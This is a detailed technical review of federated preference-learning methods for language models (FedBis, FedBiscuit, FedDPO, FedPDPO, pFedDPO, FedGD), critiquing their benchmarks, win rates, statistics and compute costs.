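In the question-answering benchmark, the selector learns from the clients' data to compare Reddit users' answers to Reddit questions. The server then applies it to pairs of machine-written answers, some of which respond to safety prompts. A selector that has learned to reject rude or careless comments may have little basis for choosing between two polite, well-formed answers. The language model still improved, and the best win rates came with the safety prompts. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the selector on the server's pairs. A developer could measure this agreement to within about five percentage points by having annotators label 400 of the pairs.

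The pairs also go out of date during training, because the starting model wrote them and DPO changes how the model writes. If the model has already learned to give short answers, it will learn little more from comparisons between short and long ones. The server can generate new pairs with the updated model and label them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. With enough pairs per round, each update brings the model closer to the target model, so its next answers include more of the kind the target model would write, and the next update has a smaller error.

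*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that repeated labelling can be expensive and describes generating one batch before training as a compromise. Wu and colleagues generate one batch, but the expense of labelling isn't a good reason to do so here, because a selector needs so little compute to label answers. Most of the compute for another round would go to generating the answers.

More rounds with the same selector move the model closer to the answers the selector picks, which may not be the ones people prefer. In Sun and colleagues' second round on Llama 3's own answers, the win rate rose by ten points and the average answer became 23% longer. As the answers change, they also become less like those the selector was trained on. More rounds on the server can't correct this, because clients have to compare the new answers and retrain the selector.

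If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, what DPO learns also depends on which answers the server samples, even with unlimited data, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves. Among the three clients in the earlier example, majorities prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed to reassuring, and reassuring to short. Most labels will therefore favour short answers if the language model mostly writes short and detailed ones, but will count against them if it mostly writes short and reassuring ones.

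The language model learns from the selector's mistakes as if they were people's preferences. The FedBis selector agreed with people on about 70% of test pairs in the July 2024 version of the paper. At that rate, the labels on roughly 12,700 of the 42,782 summary pairs would differ from a person's choice. Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose everyone prefers the short answer and the selector gets 30% of such pairs wrong at random. The average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, so the model still learns to prefer short answers, but less strongly. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If the selector regularly picks confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, DPO will teach the model to give confident wrong answers.

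The server could reduce the weight of doubtful labels by keeping the selector's probability $p$ instead of just the letter. With $m$ as the margin, the loss would be

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m)=p$. For the wine-stain pair, the selector's average lead of 0.3 gives the short answer a probability of 57%, so the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.3. With a plain label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whether the selector was 51% or 99% sure.

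### Choosing an answer without retraining

A selector can also steer a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each question, the model writes several answers, and the user sees only the one the selector picks. A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven comparisons, and a round robin takes 28. If the selector sees each pair in both orders, these double to 14 and 56. A knockout needs three successive rounds, while all the comparisons in a round robin can run at once.

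After a round robin, the server has to pick a winner from the results. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists three ways to do this: counting wins and losses, updating ratings after each comparison, as in chess, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the results.

A knockout takes less computation but leaves more to chance. The best of eight answers has to win three comparisons, and if the selector has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the best answer wins the tournament only 51% of the time. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) shows that a knockout can reliably find a nearly best option if it repeats each comparison often enough, and that the total number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of options. Repeating comparisons doesn't help much with a selector, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Losing to an almost equally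 good answer does little harm, though. When Guan and Du redrew their tournaments of eight answers five times, GPT-5.2's accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed between 80.7% and 84.0%.

The best-known result for this use of a pairwise model comes from *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Its seven-billion-parameter model generates written reasoning and then labels each of two solutions to a mathematics problem as correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a standard test, with solutions generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama solved 42.0% of the problems when it generated one solution for each.

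| How the final answer was chosen | 16 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| Highest score from EurusRM-7B, a reward model | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Pairwise model without written reasoning | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| PairJudge RM with a knockout | 61.0 | 65.6 |

A federated selector is more like the pairwise model in the third row, which outputs a preference without reasoning first. Averaged over three language models, the pairwise model had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on MATH-500, although it still beat taking a single solution. PairJudge RM also had advantages that a selector for everyday questions wouldn't have. Its training data came from problems with known answers, and its tournament never matched two solutions with the same final answer.

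Guan and Du found a similar weakness in asking a general question about which solution is better. On the competition problems, the general question gave 66.7% accuracy with one judgement per match and 69.3% with five, whereas five judges with different instructions, such as looking for mistakes or checking edge cases, reached 82.7%. They also added a judge for conciseness. Giving its vote three times the normal weight shortened the chosen solutions by 8% to 16% and reduced the number of correct answers by at most three per test. A federated selector could be added in the same way, voting for what users like while other judges check whether the answer is right.

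Wu and colleagues haven't tested their selectors as a way to choose answers for users. In the July 2024 version, a selector picked the best of several summaries, but they used this only to track its progress during training. They don't compare the picks with the output of a language model trained on the same selector's labels. That comparison would show whether DPO loses some of what the selector has learned. Using a selector to choose answers would let a developer replace an outdated selector without retraining the language model, but with eight answers per question, the model would have to write eight times as much text.

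## Results, compared with training the language model on clients directly

Instead of training a selector, clients can train the language model itself by federated averaging. Wu and colleagues compare their methods with two versions of this approach, which differ in the loss that clients minimise.

One version, which Wu and colleagues call FedAvg, uses supervised training, in which the language model learns to predict a given answer token by token. They don't explain what a client does with the rejected answer in each pair, but presumably the client trains the model only on the preferred one.

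In the other version, FedDPO, each client minimises the DPO loss on its own pairs. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO because it needs no separate reward model and because reinforcement learning is less stable, which matters more when a failed run means restarting many clients. Each client trains a LoRA adapter, while the starting model stays frozen as the reference. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the adapter has 4.2 million parameters, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each.

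The upload is small, but the client still has to run the whole language model. Even at one byte per parameter, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the weights alone take about seven gigabytes, while those of a half-billion-parameter selector take one gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. DPO also runs both answers through both the model being trained and a frozen reference model. For a 50-token question with two 200-token answers, DPO needs, by a rough count, about 12 times as much arithmetic per pair as training the small selector on both orders. A selector with seven billion parameters would need about 20% more arithmetic than DPO, so the saving in arithmetic comes entirely from using a smaller model.

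### A separate language model for each client

FedDPO trains one language model for everybody, so it has the same trouble with disagreement as FedBis. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the first convergence analysis of DPO in this setting. The resulting bound contains a term proportional to the gradient diversity, which measures how far the clients' gradients lie from their average:

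$$\kappa^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L-\nabla L_i\rVert^2$$

If two clients' gradients for a weight are 3 and −1, the average is 1 and the diversity is 4. Training for more rounds doesn't remove the diversity term from the bound, though a lower learning rate shrinks it.

Two methods from 2026 give each client some private parameters to absorb the disagreement. In FedPDPO, by Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FedPDPO*, clients share only a LoRA adapter. Each client keeps three other trained parts to itself:

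- the language model's output head, which turns its internal state into token probabilities
- a reward head, which gives each answer a score
- a small "bottleneck" layer that feeds both heads

The reward head adds a second term to the difference that DPO tries to enlarge. With $\Delta_{LM}$ for the usual difference in log-probability changes and $\Delta_{R}$ for the difference between the two reward scores, the loss is

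$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{LM}+w\,s\,\Delta_{R})\big)$$

The factor $s$ brings the two terms to the same average size, and $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. In the earlier wine stain example, $\Delta_{LM}$ was 9 and $\beta$ was 0.1, which gave a loss of 0.34. If the reward head contributes another 9, the loss drops to 0.15, and the push on the language model's probabilities falls by half. The language model then learns more from the pairs that the reward head still gets wrong.

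pFedDPO divides the model the other way round. In this method, by Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, the adapter is the private part. Each client trains the full base model together with its adapter, then uploads only the change in the base model. Jiang and Sarkar keep the adapters private because averaging them could cancel out the personal preferences they contain.

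This choice makes pFedDPO far more demanding. The table is based on a language model with seven billion parameters and rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, with each number taking two bytes.

| Method | What a client trains | Upload per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBis, 0.5B selector | The selector's adapter | 1.1 MB | One selector for the server |
| FedDPO | The language model's adapter | 8.4 MB | One shared language model |
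| FedPDPO | The same adapter and three private parts | 8.4 MB | One language model per client |
| pFedDPO | The whole language model and a private adapter | 13.5 GB | One language model per client |

Under pFedDPO, the client also has to store a gradient and two running averages for every weight if it uses AdamW, as Jiang and Sarkar do. Together with the weights, these take about 54 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. All three direct methods also require the server to give its language model to the clients, which a company may not want to do.

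### How well the personal versions work

Zhu and colleagues tested FedPDPO mostly with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters. They counted a test pair as correct if the language model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its middle column gives the result for the best of four other personalised methods, all trained with DPO.

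| Clients' data | FedDPO | Best other method | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10 clients | 76.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Code, 11 clients | 84.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| Three different datasets, 3 clients | 68.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Same, with TinyLlama-1.1B | 72.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

The gains are consistent, and each figure averages five runs. On the film reviews, removing the reward head lowered accuracy to 81.9%, still 5.5 points above FedDPO, so the other private components account for more than half of the gain.

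Clients in these tests had different kinds of data, such as code in different programming languages, and may not have disagreed about any answer. The accuracy measure is also sensitive to length. In the wine-stain example, the starting model gave the short answer a log-probability of −40 and the long one −200. For a client who prefers the long answer, DPO could substantially shift the difference towards that answer and the pair would still count as an error. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether the language model wrote better answers, which doesn't necessarily follow from ranking two given answers correctly.

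The evidence for pFedDPO is weaker. Jiang and Sarkar simulated five clients with 120 preference pairs each, again with DistilGPT2, and cut every text to 64 tokens. Accuracy after 80 rounds was about 80%, similar to FedDPO's, but they measured it on the same pairs the clients had trained on. pFedDPO reached a smaller gradient than FedDPO, as their theory predicts. Gradient diversity fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 over 70 rounds. However, they tracked it only for pFedDPO and acknowledge that part of the fall reflects general training progress. Their proof that private adapters reduce gradient diversity also relies on conditions that may not hold, such as the adapters of different clients changing the model in similar directions.

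Kahneman-Tversky optimization also trains the language model directly, but it learns from clients' ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two. Jiang and Sarkar describe a 2025 comparison by Spadea and Seneviratne in which it beat DPO on three benchmarks in federated training of Alpaca-7B. The method could suit an app with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but neither FedBis nor FedBiscuit can use data in that form.

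### The benchmark

To compare selectors with direct training, Wu and colleagues divided two public datasets among simulated clients. The summarization dataset contains 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, each labelled with the ID of the paid annotator who made it. Each of the 53 annotators is treated as a client, with between one and 12,985 comparisons. The clients therefore have a realistic range of sizes and, despite the annotators' consensus meetings, some real differences in judgement.

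The question-answering data come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). After removing long texts, Wu and colleagues had 260,814 pairs of Reddit answers on 18 topics. They divided the pairs among 200 artificial clients by drawing random proportions of each topic, so one client might have mostly cooking questions and another mostly legal ones. No question appears on more than one client, and each client has between 260 and 4,393 pairs.

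The labels for these 200 clients come from likes on Reddit, so each label combines many people's opinions, and no client represents an individual person. Cooking enthusiasts may judge answers differently from lawyers, but the benchmark has no two users who disagree about the same legal answer. It is therefore a much better test of whether a method can handle clients with different questions than of whether it can handle clients with opposite tastes.

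For summaries, a language model called Auto-J compares the trained model's output with a human-written summary for each of 6,553 posts. For questions, Wu and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. The win rates for questions include a correction for answer length.

### Results for summaries

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Auto-J preferred the trained model's summary to the human one. All the selectors here have half a billion parameters.

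| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None ("raw" model) | 67.27 | 76.79 |
| Supervised, on clients | 28.66 | 28.23 |
| FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 |
| FedBis | 86.69 | 89.63 |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.45 | 83.29 |

With 6,553 posts, the standard error of each figure is about half a percentage point, so both selector methods clearly beat the raw model and direct training according to this judge. FedBis raised Gemma's win rate by 19 points and LLaMA's by 13.

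On LLaMA, FedDPO gained 0.23 points over the raw model, well within the margin of error. On Gemma, it lost 18 points, or 27% of the raw model's win rate. The LLaMA result contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that all the baselines fell by at least 20% compared with the raw model. They attribute the decline to FedDPO training the language model on answers it would not have written itself, but they would also need to explain why the same data left LLaMA almost unchanged.

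FedDPO may also have had poor training settings. Wu and colleagues list learning rates and batch sizes for the selectors and for the server's DPO training but not for FedDPO. Ye and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.0005 in their FedDPO experiments, while Wu and colleagues used 0.000001 for DPO on the server. A similarly low rate for FedDPO might have left LLaMA almost unchanged, and a high one might have made Gemma unstable. A fair comparison would try several settings for each method.

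The poor result for supervised training is probably due more to the data than to federated training. In one example, Wu and colleagues prompt Gemma to describe a person who would look for information on a building contract. The model trained on Reddit comments replies in the voice of a lawyer who has been searching for a similar contract. It has learned to write like a Reddit user instead of following the prompt. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, where clients held answers written by GPT-4, federated supervised training scored 3.35 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 2.84 for training on one client's data alone.

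### Results for questions

Win rates on AlpacaEval are much lower because the opponent is GPT-4. All selectors for this task started from Gemma-2B. The table gives the best result for each selector method, in percent, with the error that Wu and colleagues report.

| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None ("raw" model) | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 4.80 ± 0.41 |
| Supervised, on clients | 1.88 ± 0.12 | 3.93 ± 0.23 |
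| FedDPO | 3.28 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.30 |
| Best FedBis | 4.58 ± 0.30 | 5.25 ± 0.32 |
| Best FedBiscuit | 4.14 ± 0.27 | 5.63 ± 0.34 |

FedBis clearly improved Gemma. It nearly doubled the raw model's win rate, and its lead over FedDPO is more than three times the standard error of the difference, if the reported errors are standard errors and independent. For LLaMA, the best FedBiscuit result is 0.83 points above the raw model, or about seven more wins on 805 instructions. That lead is only 1.6 standard errors, and the lead over FedDPO is 1.4. All methods answered the same instructions, so comparing them instruction by instruction might be more precise, but Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

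The best results also look better than a developer should expect, because Wu and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts and selectors:

| Server's prompts | Language model | One selector | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, two answers each | Gemma-2B | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Reddit, four answers each | Gemma-2B | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.80 |
| SafeRLHF | Gemma-2B | 4.58 | 4.03 | 3.85 |
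| Reddit, two answers each | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.06 | 5.04 | 5.42 |
| Reddit, four answers each | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.08 | 5.34 | 4.81 |
| SafeRLHF | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.42 |

The nine combinations average 3.95% for Gemma, still well above FedDPO's 3.28%. For LLaMA they average 5.23%, only 0.25 points above FedDPO.

Wu and colleagues also saved the language model after every pass over the labelled pairs and reported the best saved version. If three versions were equally good and their measured win rates varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would look about 0.25 points better than it is, which is as large as the average lead over FedDPO for LLaMA. The real effect is probably smaller, because similar versions tested on the same instructions tend to have similar errors. FedDPO may have benefited from the same selection, but the raw model could not, since it has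 only one version. Choosing the version on separate validation prompts would avoid this bias.

### Bigger selectors and more selectors

Larger selectors often produced worse language models, which is surprising because a larger selector should be better at predicting what people prefer. The table shows all the win rates for summaries.

| Selector | Language model | One selector | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
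| Qwen-2-0.5B | Gemma-2B | 86.69 | 78.45 | 73.97 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | Gemma-2B | 82.45 | 80.18 | 76.22 |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B | 77.34 | 83.81 | 83.12 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2B | 82.56 | 81.90 | 79.31 |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.63 | 83.29 | 82.04 |
| Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.22 | 91.32 | 89.93 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.87 | 90.84 | 90.54 |

Under FedBis, the selector with 1.5 billion parameters did four points worse than the one with half a billion, though both belong to the same family of models. Even the selector with seven billion parameters did worse than the smallest one when the language model was Gemma. If this holds up, it would help phones, which can run small selectors more easily. However, when three or five Qwen selectors were used, the larger ones did better, and each combination appears to come from a single training run. The half-point standard error covers only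 the choice of test posts. If repeating the training with a different random seed changed the win rate by several points, most of the differences in this table could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate with the selector's size, so the rate may have suited some selectors less well than others. The larger selector may also have predicted the annotators' choices better but steered the language model toward a style that Auto-J rates lower.

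The same table raises doubts about Wu and colleagues' account of when to use several selectors. They conclude that FedBis is better for summaries, because the annotators largely agreed, and FedBiscuit for questions, where clients differ more. But on summaries, FedBiscuit with three Gemma selectors beat FedBis with a single Gemma selector by 6.5 points for one language model and 5.1 for the other. The annotators were the same in every row, so their agreement can't explain why a single selector won in some rows and lost in others.

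For questions, the evidence that FedBiscuit is better is also weak. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, three selectors scored 0.2 points higher than one on LLaMA and 0.1 lower on Gemma. Both differences are smaller than the error of a single measurement. The results show that training on a selector's labels can help, but they give little reason to prefer FedBiscuit to the simpler method.

### What the judges reward

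None of these win rates measures whether the clients would like the new answers. Auto-J and GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, and their preferences can differ from those of the annotators or Reddit users whose choices trained the selector. The selectors agreed with people on about 70% of test pairs, but those tests didn't evaluate the language model's answers.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows why this matters. In a Reddit post, a man recalls that when he was 15, he changed a light bulb for a frail neighbour, who insisted on giving him a 50p coin. The supervised model summarises this correctly in 20 words. The FedBiscuit model uses 66 words, although the prompt asks for no more than 50. It also says the good deed made the neighbour smile, which the post never mentions. The FedBis model's summary is 34 words long and doesn't add that detail.

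The raw model's and FedDPO's summaries of this post both stop mid-sentence, probably because they reached the 80-token limit. If this happens often, part of the improvement from selectors may come from learning to finish in time. That is useful, but a developer could achieve much of it by raising the limit. Wu and colleagues don't report how many summaries were cut off or the average summary length, and Auto-J's win rates, unlike AlpacaEval's figures, aren't corrected for length.

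In another example, the prompt is a request for a tahini recipe. The raw LLaMA model and FedDPO both give a short paragraph about soaking and grinding sesame seeds. The models trained with selectors give a neat list of ingredients and numbered steps, but the list includes two tablespoons of honey, which isn't a normal ingredient of tahini. Wu and colleagues present their samples as evidence of greater accuracy, but the samples are better evidence of tidier formatting. A judge that compares thousands of answers may give more weight to the formatting than to an error like the added honey.

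A developer could use the existing benchmark for a more direct test by setting aside some of each annotator's pairs and reporting the selector's accuracy for each annotator separately. This would show whether the selector is inaccurate for some annotators even when its average accuracy is good. To test the language model, people would have to compare its answers from before and after training. Ideally, these would be the same people whose preferences trained the selector.

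### The missing comparisons

Beating the raw model shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the gain comes from the clients. The server's DPO training might improve a weak language model with almost any sensible labels. To check this, Wu and colleagues could have labelled the same pairs with a selector that had never trained on client data, or with a public model such as PairRM. If those labels produced a similar win rate, the 500 rounds of federated training would have contributed little.

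The results also lack a comparison with a federated reward model. Wu and colleagues designed the selector as a less resource-intensive replacement for one, so the natural comparison would be to train both on the same clients and have each label the same pairs on the server. Without that comparison, the advantage over FedDPO could come from the binary selector itself or from training the language model on its own answers, which a method using a reward model would also do.

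The language models are old and weak by current standards. Their raw win rates on AlpacaEval were below 5%, compared with 24.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A selector can easily improve a weak model's output by choosing answers with complete sentences and clearer structure. With a stronger model, both answers will usually be complete and well organised, so the selector has to recognise smaller differences in what people want. Wu and colleagues' results don't show whether a selector with half a billion parameters can do that.

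## Adapting a shared preference model on each client

A selector that labels answers for the server has to make one choice for all clients, but each client can also train its own copy of the shared selector further on its own preference pairs, and that copy only has to suit that client. FedBiscuit's design suggests starting this local training from a selector trained by the client's own group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* reports that when clients give opposite labels, a single selector trained by all clients can be a better starting point, even if it is no better than chance before local training.

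They reused FedBiscuit's binary selector unchanged, reading its logits for "A" and "B" as scores for the two answers, and called their models reward models. Their results therefore apply directly to selectors.

### How a selector that guesses can be a good start

To predict a user's choice, a selector has to detect how the two answers differ, for example that one is elementary and the other is at PhD level. It also has to learn which kind the user prefers. Clients with opposite tastes need the same detector, so averaging their selectors strengthens it but cancels out their opposite preferences.

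A toy selector with two weights shows how this can happen. The weight $u$ is how strongly the selector detects that the first answer is the simpler one, and $v$ is how much it favours simple answers. The first answer's lead is $uv$. Client 1 likes simple answers and client 2 dislikes them. Both take 30 training steps at a learning rate of 0.1:

| | $u$ | $v$ | Lead of the simple answer |
|---|---|---|---|
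| Starting selector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Client 1's copy | 1.49 | 1.12 | 1.67 |
| Client 2's copy | 1.49 | −1.12 | −1.67 |
| Average | 1.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The averaged selector still gives both answers a probability of 50%, but it learns a new user's preference faster. The first local step moves the lead by 0.11, compared with 0.05 from the original starting point.

This works only if the clients take several steps between averages. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, so $u$ can't grow until $v$ moves away from zero. If the server averaged after every step, $v$ would return to zero each time and $u$ would stay at 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, 30 steps would raise $u$ by only about 1%.

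The researchers saw a similar pattern when they varied local steps per round from 1 to 30. More local steps made the shared selector a better starting point, but a learning rate ten times smaller removed most of the benefit. Client drift makes it harder to find the best single selector for all clients, but it seems to help when each client will train the selector further.

### Equal and unequal groups

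The main experiment used the 40 simulated clients described earlier, who disagree about level and humour, but divided them into four groups of ten. After 200 rounds of federated averaging, the shared selector was right on 50.40% of test pairs. Each client then trained it for ten steps on its own data, and average accuracy rose to 93.45%. For comparison, the researchers trained one selector centrally for each true group. The accuracy of those selectors was 92.20% before the same local training and 91.45% after it.

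The margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, helps to explain the difference. It is negative when the selector is wrong. If each local step raised the margin by half a point, a pair at −2 would take about four steps to correct and a pair at −27 would take about 54.

The gradient quotient measures how much the gradient changes after one training step. It is the average of |new gradient / old gradient − 1| over all weights. A weight whose gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.45 contributes 0.10, while one whose gradient flips from 0.50 to −0.05 contributes 1.10. A low quotient means successive steps push the weights in nearly the same direction, so their effects add up.

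The researchers repeated the experiment with the earlier groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, in which only 10 clients prefer PhD-level answers. They also tried a version in which the server drew one client from each group in every round, plus a fifth client at random. The table gives the results after 200 rounds, with accuracy in percent.

| Groups and training | Gradient quotient | Average margin on wrong pairs | Wrong pairs corrected in ten steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
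|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: one central selector | 1.14 | −15.77 | 21.49% | 50.45 | 52.15 |
| Equal: one central selector per true group | 0.86 | −12.39 | 25.77% | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| Equal: federated averaging | 0.10 | −2.34 | 91.99% | 50.40 | 93.45 |
| Unequal: federated averaging | 0.72 | −27.02 | 2.09% | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| Unequal: same, with equal sampling | 0.27 | −3.65 | 90.62% | 54.95 | 92.35 |

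When the groups are unequal, the opposing preferences no longer cancel, and the shared selector strongly favors the majority's preferences. For almost 97% of the pairs it gets wrong, the first local step would move the margin in the right direction, but the margin is so negative that ten steps aren't enough to correct it. Drawing clients equally from the four groups restores the cancellation without any other change to the training.

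The researchers emphasise the gradient quotient, but the margin explains their results more simply. In the table, selectors whose wrong margins are closer to zero always correct more pairs. Ranking selectors by the quotient gives a different order, since federated averaging on unequal groups has a lower quotient than either kind of central training and corrects far fewer pairs. They didn't test whether just scaling down a confident selector's logits would make it easier to retrain.

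The failure of central training is surprising, because when clients are evenly split, the best single selector gives each answer 50%, a margin of zero, and training on all the data together should find it. The researchers attribute the failure to the opposing labels in each batch, but memorisation may also contribute. Each of the 40 clients holds 650 pairs for each style difference, or 26,000 in total, which is exactly the number of prompts the researchers prepared for that difference. This suggests that each pair belongs to only one client. If so, a selector can fit every label by memorising individual pairs, and its choices on new pairs will be confident but arbitrary. Central training might do better if clients with opposite tastes labelled the same pairs.

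### Finding the groups with FedGD

A real server doesn't know which clients belong together. FedGD, short for Federated Learning with Group Debiasing, spends half its rounds finding out. In the main comparison, it used 400 rounds and four groups. The first 200 worked as follows:

1. The server assigned clients to groups at random and kept one selector per group, plus a reference selector.
2. In each round, it drew clients about equally from the groups, and each client trained its own group's selector.
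3. The server set each group's selector to 40% of its old value plus 60% of the average of all copies that the group had returned since the last regrouping. It set the reference selector to the plain average of the round's copies.
4. Every 20 rounds, all clients tested the four selectors on their validation pairs and joined the one with the lowest loss. The server then reset every selector to the reference, so that none kept what it had learned from clients who had left.

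After round 200, the server fixed the groups and discarded all these selectors. It used the remaining 200 rounds to train a single new selector, again drawing clients equally from the groups. It averaged the returned copies, giving each participating group equal weight regardless of how much data its clients held. Finally, each client trained the resulting selector on its own pairs.

With equal groups, accuracy after ten local steps was 94.55% when the server discarded the reference selector and started again, compared with 87.95% when it continued training the reference selector. The researchers think the reference selector had absorbed a bias from the early rounds, when the groups were still unreliable. With equal groups, clients kept changing groups until about round 140.

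The server doesn't have to find the true groups exactly. With unequal groups, FedGD reached 91.00% when limited to two groups, 92.80% with three and 92.35% with four. Two groups were enough even though they separated clients only by level, because level was the only imbalance to correct and humour was already split 20 to 20.

Regrouping adds communication. With 40 clients and four selectors, ten regroupings require 1,600 adapter downloads, on top of 2,000 for the training rounds. FedBiscuit keeps regrouping until training ends, so it needs about twice as many extra downloads.

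### Does FedGD beat ordinary federated averaging?

The next table shows the percentage of test pairs that each client's selector got right, averaged over clients, after 10 and after 80 local steps. Every method except training only on a client's own data began with 400 rounds or an equivalent amount of central training.

| Training before local steps | Equal, 10 steps | Equal, 80 steps | Unequal, 10 steps | Unequal, 80 steps |
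|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (own data only) | 49.95 | 58.05 | 51.30 | 58.70 |
| One central selector | 53.70 | 55.40 | 56.90 | 62.60 |
| One central selector per true group | 92.15 | 91.60 | 91.70 | 91.60 |
| FedBiscuit | 66.90 | 71.45 | 77.85 | 80.80 |
| Federated averaging | 92.45 | 94.70 | 90.55 | 93.80 |
| FedGD | 94.55 | 94.30 | 92.35 | 93.75 |

Sharing one selector clearly helps, because clients that trained only on their own data were still below 60% accuracy after 80 steps. FedGD's advantage over ordinary averaging is much smaller. It is about two percentage points after ten steps, or roughly 40 of the 2,000 test pairs, and there is none after 80 steps.

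FedGD's small lead with equal groups may also come from its sampling. Even then, five clients drawn at random include all four groups in only 27% of rounds.

These results come from a single random seed, which makes the effect of longer training hard to judge. With unequal groups, ordinary averaging reached 61.75% after 200 rounds and ten local steps, but 90.55% after 400 rounds. The researchers conclude that imbalance slows federated training but doesn't prevent it from working. They don't explain why further training on a biased mix of clients would make the selector less biased, and the shorter run may have had an unlucky seed.

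FedGD's remaining benefit is faster local training. With 16 examples per step, ten steps use 160 examples and 80 steps use 1,280. By the earlier estimate, a phone that sustains a trillion operations per second would take about three minutes for ten steps and 21 minutes for 80. Few users would notice the difference if their phones trained once, overnight.

FedBiscuit's low accuracy may be partly due to its averaging rule, so it may be weaker evidence against separate selectors than it looks. The researchers used the rule as printed, which takes small steps. Each selector takes 20 full steps during warm-up and the equivalent of only about 12 more over the remaining 380 rounds, compared with 400 for the shared selector. Slow averaging may not be the whole explanation, though, because another method that gave each client a weighted mix of the four selectors didn't have this problem and still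 reached only 62.40% with equal groups after ten steps.

### Evidence from a related thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) also found that a single shared selector is the best starting point. This isn't independent confirmation, because Kim is the first author of the FedGD paper, his thesis adviser co-wrote it, and both projects used the same kinds of data and built on the FedBiscuit code.

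The thesis adds a fairer test of group selectors. Kim trained one selector for each true group with ordinary federated averaging, which avoided FedBiscuit's small steps. He divided the 200 rounds among the groups so that each client trained about as much as it would have for a shared selector. The group selectors were more accurate at first, but the shared selector overtook them after a little local training.

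Kim also found that a server with four selectors could recover the four equal groups, whether or not the groups were forced to be the same size. FedBiscuit's poor results in the later paper may therefore be due more to undertrained selectors than to wrong groups.

In another test in the thesis, Kim made the groups unequal, and the shared selector still did best with only 200 rounds. There were 15 clients who liked elementary, serious answers, 15 who liked PhD-level, humorous ones, and five in each of the other two groups, so the clients were still split 20 to 20 on both level and humour. In the later paper, the shared selector failed under imbalance. Its success may therefore depend on whether the clients are balanced on each preference, rather than on whether the groups are the same size.

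That explanation can't be complete, though. In the later paper, preferences about humour were evenly split too, but the shared selector must have favoured humorous answers as well as elementary ones, because its accuracy varied so much across the four groups, as described earlier. Perhaps both kinds of answer tend to use casual wording, so the selector extended the majority's preference for elementary answers to humorous ones.

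### Groups or shared features?

Training a separate selector for each group of users becomes less practical as the number of preferences grows. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences can divide users into 1,024 groups, but a selector needs to detect only ten differences between answers. A shared selector can learn all ten from everybody's data, and each user then supplies only the direction of each preference.

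Work on centrally collected preferences supports this division of labour. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) bounds the error of training one model per group. Using more groups reduces the error from grouping different people together but increases the error from having too little data. The paper's guarantee for a shared representation with a small personal part improves faster as data accumulates, although the researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the proof for groups works.

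*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to LoRA. All users share the adapter's matrix $B$, and user $i$ has a personal matrix $A_i$, so that user's correction is $BA_i$. In the FedGD simulation, $B$ would learn from all 40 clients' 48,000 training pairs, and each $A_i$ from one client's 1,200. The researchers prove that the estimate of $B$ improves with the total number of pairs from all users. But if the users' differences don't fit within the adapter's rank, some error remains no matter how many pairs each user supplies.

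In a federated version, clients could upload only $B$, which is about half an adapter and far smaller than the full-model updates that Jiang and Sarkar require.

### Results on real annotators

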